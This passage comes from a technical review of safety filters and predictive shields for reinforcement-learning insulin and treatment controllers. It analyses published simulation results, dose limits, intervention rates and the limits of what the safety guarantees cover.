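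AAPS, an open-source insulin app for Android phones, includes a similar check. It limits each automatic bolus to the smallest of three amounts, one of which is the amount left before the user reaches their maximum insulin on board. As with the daily limit on paracetamol, adding the remaining allowance to the state means a cumulative limit can be enforced by checking only the next dose. However, the software has to estimate insulin on board from past doses and an assumed curve of how insulin wears off.

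### Low glucose on permitted doses

Zhang and colleagues tested their controller on 10 virtual adults and adolescents, each with three random seeds, under normal operation and four kinds of disturbance. The planner uses a learned model to forecast glucose for the next hour under many candidate dose sequences. It then proposes the first dose of the sequence with the lowest predicted penalty. The planner penalizes low glucose more than high glucose and gives extra weight to the worst fifth of its forecasts.

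The table shows time in range and time below range. The "worst fifth" is the two patients with the most time below range, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Condition | Time in range | Time below range, all patients | Worst fifth | Other eight patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Random errors in the dose | 72.6% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
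| Random errors in the sensor | 77.6% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% of sensor readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Doses delayed by one cycle | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% | 2.3% |

Under normal operation, patients had low glucose for an average of 3.8% of the time, which meets the usual clinical target of less than 4%. But the two worst-affected patients had low glucose for 2.6 hours a day. With 5% of readings missing, this rose to nine hours a day, while the average for the other eight barely changed. Random sensor errors did not change time in range, but they almost tripled time below range in the worst-affected fifth of patients.

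The Safety Layer could not prevent this because its limits do not depend on glucose. After a given dose, it permits the same range of doses whether glucose is 55 or 250. To block a dose because glucose is likely to fall too low, a filter must forecast glucose.

Patients had more high glucose and more low glucose when the controller did not know about meals. After an unannounced meal with 90 g of carbohydrate, glucose peaked at 324 mg/dL. Time below range was 6.9% on average and 20.6% in the worst fifth. In a larger group of 30 virtual patients, adolescents spent 5.8% of the time below range and adults 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the adolescents' results to higher insulin sensitivity. The main configuration applied the same limits to everyone, so a dose that was modest for one patient could be large for another.

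### Different planners with the same limits

Zhang and colleagues also placed the Safety Layer after three standard reinforcement learning policies: PPO, SAC and TD3. Patients' glucose was below range 25.8% of the time under SAC and 34.7% under TD3, or more than eight hours a day. PPO kept glucose in range only 23.9% of the time. All three policies had the same dose limits as the planner, so keeping doses within those limits was not enough to make a poor policy safe.

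Those policies differ from the planner in many ways, so changing only the planner's objective gives a more controlled comparison. When the planner minimised average predicted cost, with no extra weight on bad or uncertain forecasts, time below range was 6.1% on average and 18.4% in the worst fifth. The full objective reduced these figures to 3.8% and 11.0%. The limits were the same, so the improvement came from choosing better doses within them.

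Zhang and colleagues tried another variant, in which a learned policy suggested some of the planner's candidate doses. Under normal operation, average time below range rose from 3.8% to 4.0%, but in the worst fifth it fell from 11.0% to 6.7%. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected this variant.

### Figures that do not agree

Most of the published analyses put the controller's time below range in the worst fifth at 11.0% under normal operation, but one comparison with other controllers puts it at 7.3%. The same comparison gives 10.1% for a safe reinforcement learning method, so which of the two was better for the worst-affected patients depends on which figure for the controller is correct.

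The statistical comparisons also cast doubt on the 3.8% average. Zhang and colleagues matched runs by patient and seed, and report that time below range was 10.1 percentage points lower with their controller than with SAC and 20.1 points lower than with TD3. For matched runs, the average difference must equal the difference between the averages. Subtracting these differences from SAC's 25.8% and TD3's 34.7% gives 15.7% and 14.6% for the controller. Either figure would be far above the 4% target.

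A separate analysis describes four difficult patients who spent between 16.9% and 38.9% of their time below range. If these were four of the 10 patients under normal operation, the overall average would be at least 10.9%.

Whichever figures are right, the controller had less time below range than SAC and TD3, which both had a great deal of low glucose despite the layer. The contradictions therefore do not change the finding that dose limits did not protect patients from a poor policy. However, the 3.8% is not a reliable estimate of how well the controller works, even in simulation.

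### Reading an intervention rate

In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the Safety Layer changed every proposal, by an average of 1.665 units, about ten times the average dose. They suggest that the limits were too tight, the proposals too aggressive or poorly calibrated, or both. By comparison, the mask in the Singapore diabetes study changed at most 2.7% of the recommendations of ordinary conservative Q-learning.

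The direction of the changes would help to distinguish these explanations. The average doesn't show it, but some of it can be worked out. A changed proposal always ends up at one end of the permitted range, and the layer changed 100% of proposals, so every dose was at one end. Once delivery has reached zero, every later dose must be a multiple of 0.75 units, so to average 0.16 units per cycle, the controller can have given a non-zero dose in at most 21% of cycles. In the rest it gave zero, and since the layer had changed the proposal, the planner must have proposed a negative dose.

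If the intervention rate and the daily insulin total describe the same kind of run, most of the changes replaced impossible negative doses with zero rather than preventing overdoses. A developer could check this quickly by plotting the proposed doses.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes *action aliasing*, an effect that could produce proposals far outside the permitted range. Projection maps many forbidden actions to the same permitted one, so they all earn the same reward. For example, if the previous dose was 0.5 units, proposals of −0.1 and −3 both become 0. Zhang and colleagues' planner applies the projection before it forecasts glucose, so both proposals get the same predicted cost and nothing steers the planner towards the permitted range. A proposal can therefore be far outside the range even when the projected dose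 is sensible.

High intervention rates also occur when a policy is developed separately from its filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier studies in which policies without information about the filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions. In simulated flight tests by Krasowski and colleagues, lower intervention rates often went with higher rewards. A high rate is therefore a reason to examine both the policy and the limits.

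However, a low intervention rate is not evidence that a policy is safe. If a policy proposes 1.0 unit at every cycle, the Safety Layer makes no further changes once the dose has reached 1.0, so the intervention rate is close to zero. The patient still receives about 288 units a day, six times the average in the study.

Zhang and colleagues also tried limits adapted to each patient's insulin sensitivity and risk group. The table compares these limits with the uniform ones under normal operation.

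| Measure | Uniform limits | Adapted limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 100% | 72% |
| Average change per cycle | 1.665 units | 0.86 units |
| Time in range | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The average change fell by almost half, partly because the layer left 28% of proposals unchanged. The changes it did make averaged about 1.2 units, which is still large. Time below range fell by 0.6 percentage points, or about nine minutes a day. The direction is encouraging, but glucose improved much less than interventions fell, and the comparison has no confidence intervals.

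An intervention rate also counts blocked dangerous proposals and blocked safe ones together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous. A filter that blocks exactly those 100 has an intervention rate of 10%, and so does one that blocks 100 safe proposals and lets every dangerous one through. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) separately measures how many safe actions a filter refuses and how many hazards it accepts. In a simulated test with a moving ball, filters set to accept about 2% of hazards typically refused between 26% and 34% of safe actions when they used one internal description of the scene, and 14% to 18% when they used another. For insulin, a developer could make a similar comparison in a simulator by running each changed proposal with and without the filter.

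### Limits learned from data

Projection became well known in reinforcement learning partly through Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They wanted to control physical systems such as data-centre cooling without ever exceeding a limit, even during training. Their safety layer limits the state of the system, for example its temperature, so it has to predict what each action will do. It uses a simple approximation:

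$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a$$

Here $c(s)$ is the current value of the limited quantity, $c(s')$ is its value one step later, and the vector $g(s)$ gives the effect of each part of the action. A small neural network learns $g$ from recorded steps. If only one limit matters at a time, the nearest permitted action is

$$\tilde a=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\Big)$$

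where $C$ is the maximum allowed. The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. If there is no excess, $\lambda$ is zero and the action stays the same.

When a filter trims two drugs at once, the projected doses depend on the units in which each drug is measured. Suppose two sedatives each add one point per unit to a combined score, which may not exceed 10. The policy proposes 8 units of the first and 6 of the second, which is 4 points too many. Projection takes 2 units off each, giving 6 and 4. If the software records the second drug in tenths of a unit, the same proposal is 8 and 60, and the nearest permitted point is about 4.0 and 59.6. The patient then gets about 4 units of the first drug and almost 6 of the second. The developer therefore has to decide what "nearest" should mean clinically, for instance by giving more weight to changes in the drug that matters more to the patient.

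Dalal and colleagues tested their layer in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. They first trained the prediction model on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. With the layer, none of the 10 training runs in any task broke a limit. When they instead penalized approaching the boundary, many violations remained at every setting they tried. They set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries, which gave the layer time to correct the course.

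*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a version of the layer failed to reduce violations during training in simulations with highly nonlinear dynamics, where the linear approximation was inaccurate. It adds that the layer cannot guarantee that a safe action exists.

Dalal and colleagues found that a model trained on less varied actions could make a worse safety layer even when it predicted more accurately. Clinicians' records contain far less variation than random actions do, so a model trained on them may be wrong about the unusual doses for which a filter is most needed.

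The method also relies on actions taking effect fairly quickly. Insulin given under the skin has its peak effect about an hour after the dose, which is 12 cycles later in Zhang and colleagues' system. A model that predicts only the next reading would predict almost the same value for a safe dose and a dangerous one.

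## Forecasting the patient's response before a dose is given

Insulin takes about an hour to reach its peak effect, so a filter that enforces a glucose limit has to forecast glucose levels before it allows a dose.

A cap on insulin on board already contains a crude estimate of this kind. When glucose is above the reference level, the cap in Ozaslan and colleagues' pregnancy controller allows extra insulin $u$ on top of the basal dose only if

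$$G-CF\,(\text{IOB}+u)\ge G_{\text{ref}}$$

The left-hand side is the level glucose would reach once all the active insulin had worked, if nothing else affected it. For the woman whose first correction was still active at 185 mg/dL, a second full correction would bring her glucose to about 50. The formula leaves out any meal she may be digesting, exercise, and changes in how strongly she responds to insulin. A predictive shield replaces the formula with a model that predicts glucose over time, and it discourages or blocks treatments forecast to cause harm.

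### The original shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced shields to reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. Once the valve opens or closes, it has to stay that way for three seconds.

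A filter that checked only the current level would allow a controller to open the valve at 98 litres. Up to 6 litres could then flow in, and none out, before the valve could close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though no limit has yet been broken.

To find such limits, the software treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the model allows. It removes every state from which the environment could force an overflow or an empty tank, however many moves that takes. The shield then permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are among the remaining states. Each remaining state has at least one permitted action, whereas the stroke rules left none for patients with both atrial fibrillation and kidney failure.

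The guarantee of any verified filter depends on the accuracy of its model. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game against the environment, and they count the game as won if the environment makes a move that the model rules out. The width of a pipe firmly limits how fast a tank can fill, but responses to insulin vary so much that planning for every possible one would leave few useful doses. Kwon and colleagues therefore check a forecast of the patient's likely response.

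### Trained on one patient, tested on nine others

Their shield addresses a failure they first measured in unfiltered policies. They trained eight constrained algorithms in a simulator of type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. For each type, they trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, each on a single virtual patient. They then tested each policy for seven days on the nine other patients in its group. The table gives the average time in range over three random seeds. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag use a Lagrange multiplier, and the others enforce the cost limit in related ways.

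| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points. All seven met Kwon and colleagues' targets on the training patient, a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5, but none met them on the unseen patients. (The risk index combines high and low glucose and weights low glucose more heavily.) The eighth algorithm, PCPO, controlled glucose badly even on the patient it had trained on, so its performance could not fall much further.

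This is a severe test because each policy trained on only one patient, for five million five-minute steps (the equivalent of 47 years), and so could not learn how patients differ. Kwon and colleagues chose this design to imitate a shortage of patient data, but a developer with the same simulator could have trained on many virtual patients and would probably have seen a smaller loss. The experiment shows that meeting a constraint on one patient does not carry over to others, but it doesn't show how large a loss to expect from a policy trained more broadly.

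The unseen patients still averaged 74% to 78% time in range under the seven better algorithms, above the 70% that clinicians commonly aim for. Low glucose was the larger concern, even though the simulator limits boluses for all policies, including those without a shield. It rejects any bolus when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, requires an hour between boluses and allows at most eight a day.

### How the predictive shield works

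Every five minutes, the policy assigns a probability to each combination of bolus size and amount of carbohydrate to eat. The shield then adjusts these probabilities, depending on current glucose, before the system recommends anything.

| Current glucose | Action of the shield |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | Favours rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 g, and penalises every bolus |
| 60 to just under 80 | Makes no forecast |
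| 80 or above | Forecasts the effect of the likeliest actions and penalises the risky ones |

When glucose is 80 or above, the shield takes the policy's $k$ most probable bolus sizes and pairs each with every amount of carbohydrate. For each pair, a model predicts glucose over the next two hours. The shield penalises the pair if the lowest predicted value is under 80 or the highest is over an upper threshold somewhat below 180. If it finds no risk, it leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged.

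Suppose glucose is 150 and the model predicts a low point of 96 with no bolus, 83 with one unit and 74 with two. The shield penalises the two-unit dose because 74 is below its threshold of 80. That threshold is 10 points above the clinical limit of 70 because the model's predictions may be wrong by a few points.

A separate rule needs no forecast. Whenever glucose is between 70 and 180, the shield penalises all but the two lowest bolus levels.

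The forecasting model has to suit patients it has never seen. It contains several neural networks that each produce a candidate glucose curve, and it predicts a weighted sum of these curves. For each patient, the software chooses the weights that best reproduce recent readings:

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w}\;\|Gw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

The columns of $G$ are the candidate curves for past periods, $y$ contains the changes in glucose that followed, and the last term keeps the weights small. If a patient's glucose drops sharply after insulin, the curves that fall steeply get more weight. Personalizing the weights takes no retraining, but it reduced the average error by only 1% to 10% compared with fixed weights.

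### The zone without a forecast

Kwon and colleagues switch the forecast off when glucose is between 60 and 80 because small prediction errors have too large an effect in that range. At 79, for example, a slight change in the prediction can change the rating of every action from safe to risky and back, and the shield made repeated, unnecessary corrections, such as giving more rescue carbohydrate.

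This leaves no forecast when glucose is low, which is when a dosing mistake is most dangerous. The simulator rejects boluses when glucose is below 70, but a patient at 75 whose glucose is falling can still get a small unchecked bolus. A plain action limit, such as no bolus below 80, would prevent this without a forecast and so without the instability.

### Time in range with the shield

The next table shows how many points of time in range the shield added for each algorithm.

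| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |

The largest gain, 14.15 points for PPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes with a pump, is equivalent to 3.4 more hours in range per day. The gains of 13% to 14% for strong algorithms in the paper's abstract apply only to this type of diabetes. The average gain across all 24 combinations is 5.6 points. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average of 6.08, but the eight figures in their table average 4.5. The published average probably omits CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that the shield did not help, because leaving them out gives 6.06.

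Some of the gains are also uncertain. With only three seeds, shielded RCPO in type 2 diabetes with a pump had a time in range of 84% and a standard deviation of 10 points.

Among patients without a pump, glucose became more variable under three of the algorithms (PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag), even though time in range rose. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, increased by 4 to 5 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue carbohydrate is responsible, because it raises glucose quickly. They consider the added variability an acceptable trade-off for avoiding severe hypoglycaemia.

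These runs assumed that patients followed every recommendation the simulator accepted. When patients followed only half of them, the shield still added 1.9 to 5.0 points. But for this test the researchers tried several penalty sizes and reported whichever gave the best time in range, which favours the shield.

### Fixed rules and forecasts

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield that makes no forecast and follows three rules. If glucose is below 70, the patient must eat rescue carbohydrate and may not have a bolus. If it is above 250 and less than 2 units of insulin are active, the patient must have a bolus. If it is below 100 and falling, the patient may not have a bolus. The table compares the two shields for PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes.

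| Measure | No shield | Fixed rules | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Risk index | 5.5 | 9.4 | 3.9 |

The event rates cannot be shares of time, because without a shield they and the time in range total only 94%. They are still useful for comparing the columns.

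The pattern was similar for the other algorithms. Fixed rules gave less time in range than no shield in 18 of 24 comparisons and a worse risk index in 23. The paper's main explanation is overshooting, in which a forced bolus drives glucose too low, the patient then has to eat, and glucose rises again. An appendix instead attributes the results to the rule that blocks insulin, which lets glucose climb. The experiment applied all three rules together, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The rule that blocks insulin resembles a feature of commercial pumps that researchers have tested in patients, and the poor results may be due more to the rules that force a bolus or a meal.

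Fixed rules resulted in fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield in 21 of the 24 comparisons, but more high-glucose events in 23. That might be the better trade-off for a patient who has had severe hypoglycaemia and no longer feels the warning signs.

Rules could also do better overall than the predictive shield when the underlying policy was very poor. Without a pump, PCPO reached a time in range of 47.3% with rules and 45.4% with the predictive shield. Kwon and colleagues explain that their shield only adjusts the policy's probabilities, so it can do little if the policy gives good actions almost no probability. They name CUP as another example, but in their tables CUP did better with the predictive shield for every type of diabetes.

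PCPO produced the worst policy but triggered the predictive shield least often, at 17% of decisions compared with 28% to 34% for the other algorithms. Choosing the policy with the lowest intervention rate would therefore have meant choosing PCPO's.

### A shorter forecast, or none

Two insulin controllers from other groups show why the length of the forecast matters. Every five minutes, the controller in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned glucose model to simulate 30 possible dose sequences over the next 30 minutes. It discards every sequence in which predicted glucose crosses a safety threshold and delivers the first dose of the best remaining one. Unlike the shield of Kwon and colleagues, it removes risky options completely.

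In ten virtual adults, the filter and planner together raised time in range from 69.97% to 72.51%, or about 37 minutes a day. Standard treatment with basal and mealtime insulin achieved 69.85%, although it used advance information about meals. Time below range was 1.52% with the new controller and 0.86% with standard treatment. In children, the controller did worse than standard treatment, which Huang and colleagues attribute to children's faster and larger swings in glucose.

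The filter forecasts only half an hour ahead, but the drug peaks after an hour, so a dose can pass because its main effect comes after the forecast ends. The threshold is also unclear. In one passage, a sequence is unsafe if glucose is predicted to fall below 70 mg/dL or rise above 250, and in another only if it is predicted to fall below 54. Neither version has a margin for error, although the filter starts working as soon as the model's typical error drops below 15 mg/dL, so a patient with a forecast of 71 could easily end up at 60.

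If all 30 sequences are unsafe, the controller falls back on a formula that multiplies the policy's dose by

$$\frac{G_t}{112.5}\times\Big(\frac{G_t}{G_{t-1}}\Big)^2$$

where $G_t$ is the current reading and $G_{t-1}$ the previous one. The result is reduced further at night and set to zero below 54 mg/dL. If glucose has fallen from 100 to 90, the factor is 0.65, so the patient gets about two-thirds of the proposed dose.

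In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) had earlier applied the same formula to every dose without using a forecast, and stopped insulin when glucose was below 80 mg/dL. Neither their policy nor the formula accounts for how much insulin is already active. For the woman whose glucose is steady at 185 mg/dL an hour after a correction, this safety module would multiply the next dose by 1.64.

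The controller nevertheless did well in a ten-day simulation of 30 virtual patients. Median time in range was 87.45%, no patient spent more than 2% of the time below 70 mg/dL, and none had severe hypoglycaemia. The largest single dose was 0.52 units, which limits how far doses can stack. Zhao and colleagues did not test the controller without the safety module, so the module's contribution is unknown.

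Both groups trained a separate policy for each virtual patient and tested it on that same patient, so their results don't measure the loss that Kwon and colleagues found with new patients. Zhao and colleagues estimate that learning a policy for one real person this way could take more than a decade, with frequent treatment failures during that time.

### What the guarantee covers

Kwon and colleagues support their shield with a theorem about low glucose. It assumes that the forecasting model is reliable in the following sense. For any action $a$,

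$$\Pr\Big(\max_{\tau}\big(\hat G_\tau(a)-G_\tau(a)\big)\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $\hat G_\tau$ is the predicted glucose and $G_\tau$ the true glucose at time $\tau$ within the next two hours. The chance that the model overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ at any point in that window is at most $\alpha$. If the shield permits an action only when predicted glucose stays at or above $70+\varepsilon$, true glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

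The proof assumes that the model overestimates glucose by at most $\varepsilon$. True glucose is then at least the prediction minus $\varepsilon$, and since the prediction is at least $70+\varepsilon$, true glucose is at least 70. The only difficulty is justifying the assumption about the model's error.

The shield uses $\varepsilon=10$ mg/dL, roughly twice the model's root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, the model would overestimate by more than 10 mg/dL at about 1.2% of time points. But the theorem requires all 24 points in the two-hour forecast to be within this margin, and up to 28% of forecasts could fail to meet that requirement.

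An appendix reports much larger errors. With personal weights, the average absolute error was 8 to 9 mg/dL for adolescents and adults with type 2 diabetes. For type 1, it was 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children. With an average error of 30 mg/dL, a margin of 10 mg/dL can give 99% reliability only if nearly all the large errors are underestimates of glucose. The forecasts also use the time and size of the next scheduled meal. If the patient skips that meal, the model will tend to overestimate glucose, which is the dangerous kind of error.

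The assumption must also hold for every action the shield checks, in every situation, while a test set measures only an average. Suppose the model overestimates glucose by too much in 1% of cases, and the shield permits half of the actions it checks. The shield permits actions because their predicted glucose is high, so all of these overestimates may be among the permitted actions, which would make the failure rate there 2%.

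### Penalties that leave risky doses possible

The theorem describes a shield that permits some actions and blocks the rest. The one that Kwon and colleagues tested blocks nothing outright. It computes

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a|s)\propto\pi(a|s)\,e^{M(s,a)}$$

where $M$ is zero for an action without a penalty and −5, −10 or −15 for a risky one. They chose one of these values for each algorithm by its results on validation data.

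A penalty of −5 divides the odds of an action by about 148. If the policy gives a risky dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, the shield reduces the risky dose to 5.7%. If the policy gives the risky dose 99.9%, the shield only reduces it to 87%, though a penalty of −10 would reduce it to 4.3%. Unlike a mask, which blocks a dose whatever its probability, the shield is weakest when the policy gives a risky dose a very high probability. This can happen with a patient unlike the one it was trained on.

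Another gap is that the shield forecasts the patient's response to only the $k$ most likely bolus sizes. Penalising those sizes makes all the unchecked ones more likely. The rule against larger boluses limits this effect when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, but the rule does not apply above 180.

Blocking risky doses instead of penalising them would be easy to program, but the shield would then need a fallback for when every option looks risky. The forecast also stops after two hours, so a dose passes if glucose is 81 at that point and still falling, even if only carbohydrate could then prevent hypoglycaemia. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a safe action always remains.

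### One decision and many

Even with a perfect block and a reliable model, the theorem covers only a single decision. If each decision independently had a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that 100 decisions in a row were all safe would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The system makes 288 decisions a day, and the chance that all of them were safe would be 5.5%.

Real decisions are not independent, because successive two-hour forecasts overlap and a model that misjudges a patient once will tend to misjudge her again. Failures would then cluster in fewer patients, so more than 37% of patients might get through 100 decisions safely. But without independence, the theorem guarantees nothing for a sequence this long, since 100 risks of 1% can add up to 100%.

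A guarantee for the whole course of treatment has to divide the permitted risk among the decisions. According to a theorem in *RECREG* (2026), if decision $t$ may add a risk of at most $\epsilon_t$ and

$$\sum_t\epsilon_t\le\epsilon$$

then the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This needs no independence, but it does require a backup policy that would itself keep the risk within $\epsilon$ from the start.

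The seven-day test by Kwon and colleagues contains 2,016 decisions. If an overall failure risk of 1% is split equally among them, each decision is allowed a risk of about 0.0005%. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 600,000 independent forecasts without a failure.

### Turning a budget into a limit for each decision

The same idea works for costs. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a budget $B$ for the total cost over $T$ decisions and converts it into a limit for the next one:

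$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}$$

$C_t$ is the cost so far, so the limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining decisions. The method can lower this limit when conditions look dangerous. If the cost of the policy's proposed action exceeds the limit, the filter replaces it with a safer action.

This keeps the total within the budget because each decision uses at most an equal share of what is left, so what is left can never become negative. Tomashevskiy proves the result by assuming that the limits add up to no more than $B$, which this simpler argument doesn't need and which may not be true. For example, if the first nine of ten decisions use none of the budget, the limit for the last is the whole budget, so the ten limits add up to more than $B$.

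The argument also shows that the budget share $\tau_t$ never falls as long as every decision stays within its limit. The filter is therefore strictest at the beginning and becomes more permissive after a cautious start, whereas Tomashevskiy says that it tightens as the budget runs down.

The patient in the earlier example has a limit of 4 g of paracetamol a day and six chances to take 1 g. At 6 a.m. the limit on her next dose is $4/6$, or 0.67 g, and at 10 a.m. it is 0.8 g, so the filter blocks both doses. From 2 p.m. the limit is exactly 1 g, and she can take all four remaining doses. This happens to suit her because her pain is worst at night, but a patient with severe pain in the morning would have to wait eight hours for the first dose. The conversion that Wachi and colleagues describe checks only whether the next dose fits into the remaining budget. It would allow a dose at 6 a.m. and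 enforce the daily limit just as reliably.

Suppose the cost is yes-or-no and a patient's budget is 2 violations in 20 decisions. The first limit is 2/20, or 0.1. A violation has a cost of 1, so the filter blocks every violation until only two decisions remain. The limit is then 2/2, or 1, and both decisions may be violations.

When the limit is on cumulative dose, the amount each action adds to the total is known in advance, and giving nothing always stays within the limit. When the limit is on something that depends on the patient's state, such as minutes of low glucose, the filter needs a forecast again, and the guarantee depends on the forecast's accuracy. Tomashevskiy tested the method only in driving simulators, where the limit was on closeness to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, but in the merging task with the most changeable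 traffic, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter based on the remaining budget and an estimate of all future cost, instead of dividing the budget equally. In principle, such a filter could allow the morning dose for a patient who will need little later in the day. But because the estimate is learned from data, the bound on the total cost includes terms for its errors. The method's stated objective is again to limit an average over episodes.

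## Learning and evaluating a policy together with its filter

Suppose a doctor can give a patient treatment A or treatment B. After A, the best next treatment is worth 10 points, but a safety rule forbids it, and the permitted alternatives are worth 0. After B, the best next treatment is worth 6 and is permitted. If the first step earns no reward and there is no discount, a policy trained without the rule learns $Q(A)=10$ and $Q(B)=6$. It recommends A, and the filter allows it because A breaks no rule. At the next visit, the filter blocks the treatment that gave A its value, so the patient's total is 0.

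Training can take the filter into account by limiting the maximum in the Bellman equation to the feasible set:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in A_F(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Now $Q(A)=0$ and $Q(B)=6$, so the policy recommends B and the total is 6.

The Singapore diabetes rules could cause the same problem. Suppose a patient's eGFR is 47 and falling. A policy trained without the rules might postpone an SGLT2 inhibitor because starting it at the next visit looks just as good. By then the eGFR is 43, and the filter blocks the drug. Training with the rules would have lowered the estimated value of waiting.

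### Where to put the filter

Adding the filter only at execution takes the least work, since a changed rule requires no retraining. But the policy then chooses earlier treatments without accounting for later limits, as with treatment A. The Q-values are also too high for the policy and filter combined, since they include rewards from treatments that the filter will block.

Restricting the learning target to feasible treatments corrects both problems and keeps the inflated values of rare, forbidden treatments from spreading to earlier states. However, the rules have to exist before training, and the developer has to retrain the policy when they change. Recorded decisions that broke a rule become useless for learning values, because no target refers to them. The filter must also stay on at execution, since changing the target doesn't stop a policy from recommending a forbidden treatment.

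A planner, which simulates what would follow each option, can apply the filter at every simulated step, as Zhang and colleagues' insulin planner does with its dose limits. It then predicts 0 for A and 6 for B without retraining. But this requires a model of the patient and many checks. For example, 100 candidate plans of 12 steps each need 1,200 checks per decision, which is fast if each check only compares a dose with a maximum but slow if each one is a two-hour glucose forecast. Many planners also simulate only a few steps and use a stored Q-value for everything after that. If the Q-value was learned without the filter, a planner that stops simulating too early will still give A a value of 10.

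| Where the filter acts | Choice and total | After a rule changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution only | A, 0 | Edit the rule | Earlier decisions ignore later limits |
| Execution and learning target | B, 6 | Edit the rule and retrain | The values fit only one set of rules |
| Execution and simulated steps | B, 6 | Edit the rule | Needs a patient model and many checks |

A policy trained with a filter may also come to depend on it. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested game-playing programs after removing the mask that had blocked invalid moves during training. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), programs scored between 0.9 and 1.0 in one game with the mask and between 0.1 and 0.3 without it. Because the mask had removed every invalid move during training,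 the networks had not learned to recognise which moves were valid. In a harder game, programs trained only with masks scored −0.9 without the true mask, while a version that had also learned to predict the mask scored 43.2 using its own predictions.

Training a treatment policy behind a metformin mask likewise does not teach it to avoid metformin at an eGFR of 27. If the mask fails, the software should therefore stop making recommendations instead of passing on unfiltered ones. A learned prediction of the mask would be a poor substitute for a written rule, because it can be wrong for the patients the rule protects.

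### A guideline for ventilator settings

*Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (den Hengst, Otten and colleagues, 2024) compares filtering a finished policy with filtering the Q-function during training. The records cover 10,581 periods of ventilation in MIMIC-III, with a decision every four hours, according to *Learning to Behave* (den Hengst, 2023), a thesis that includes the study.

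Each decision sets the size of each breath (tidal volume), the share of oxygen in the air, and the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. The software sorts each setting into seven bins, which gives $7^3=343$ combinations. To protect the lungs from overstretching, the guideline limits tidal volume and links PEEP to oxygen, so that patients who need more oxygen also get a higher PEEP. Den Hengst's version permits the same 72 combinations for every patient.

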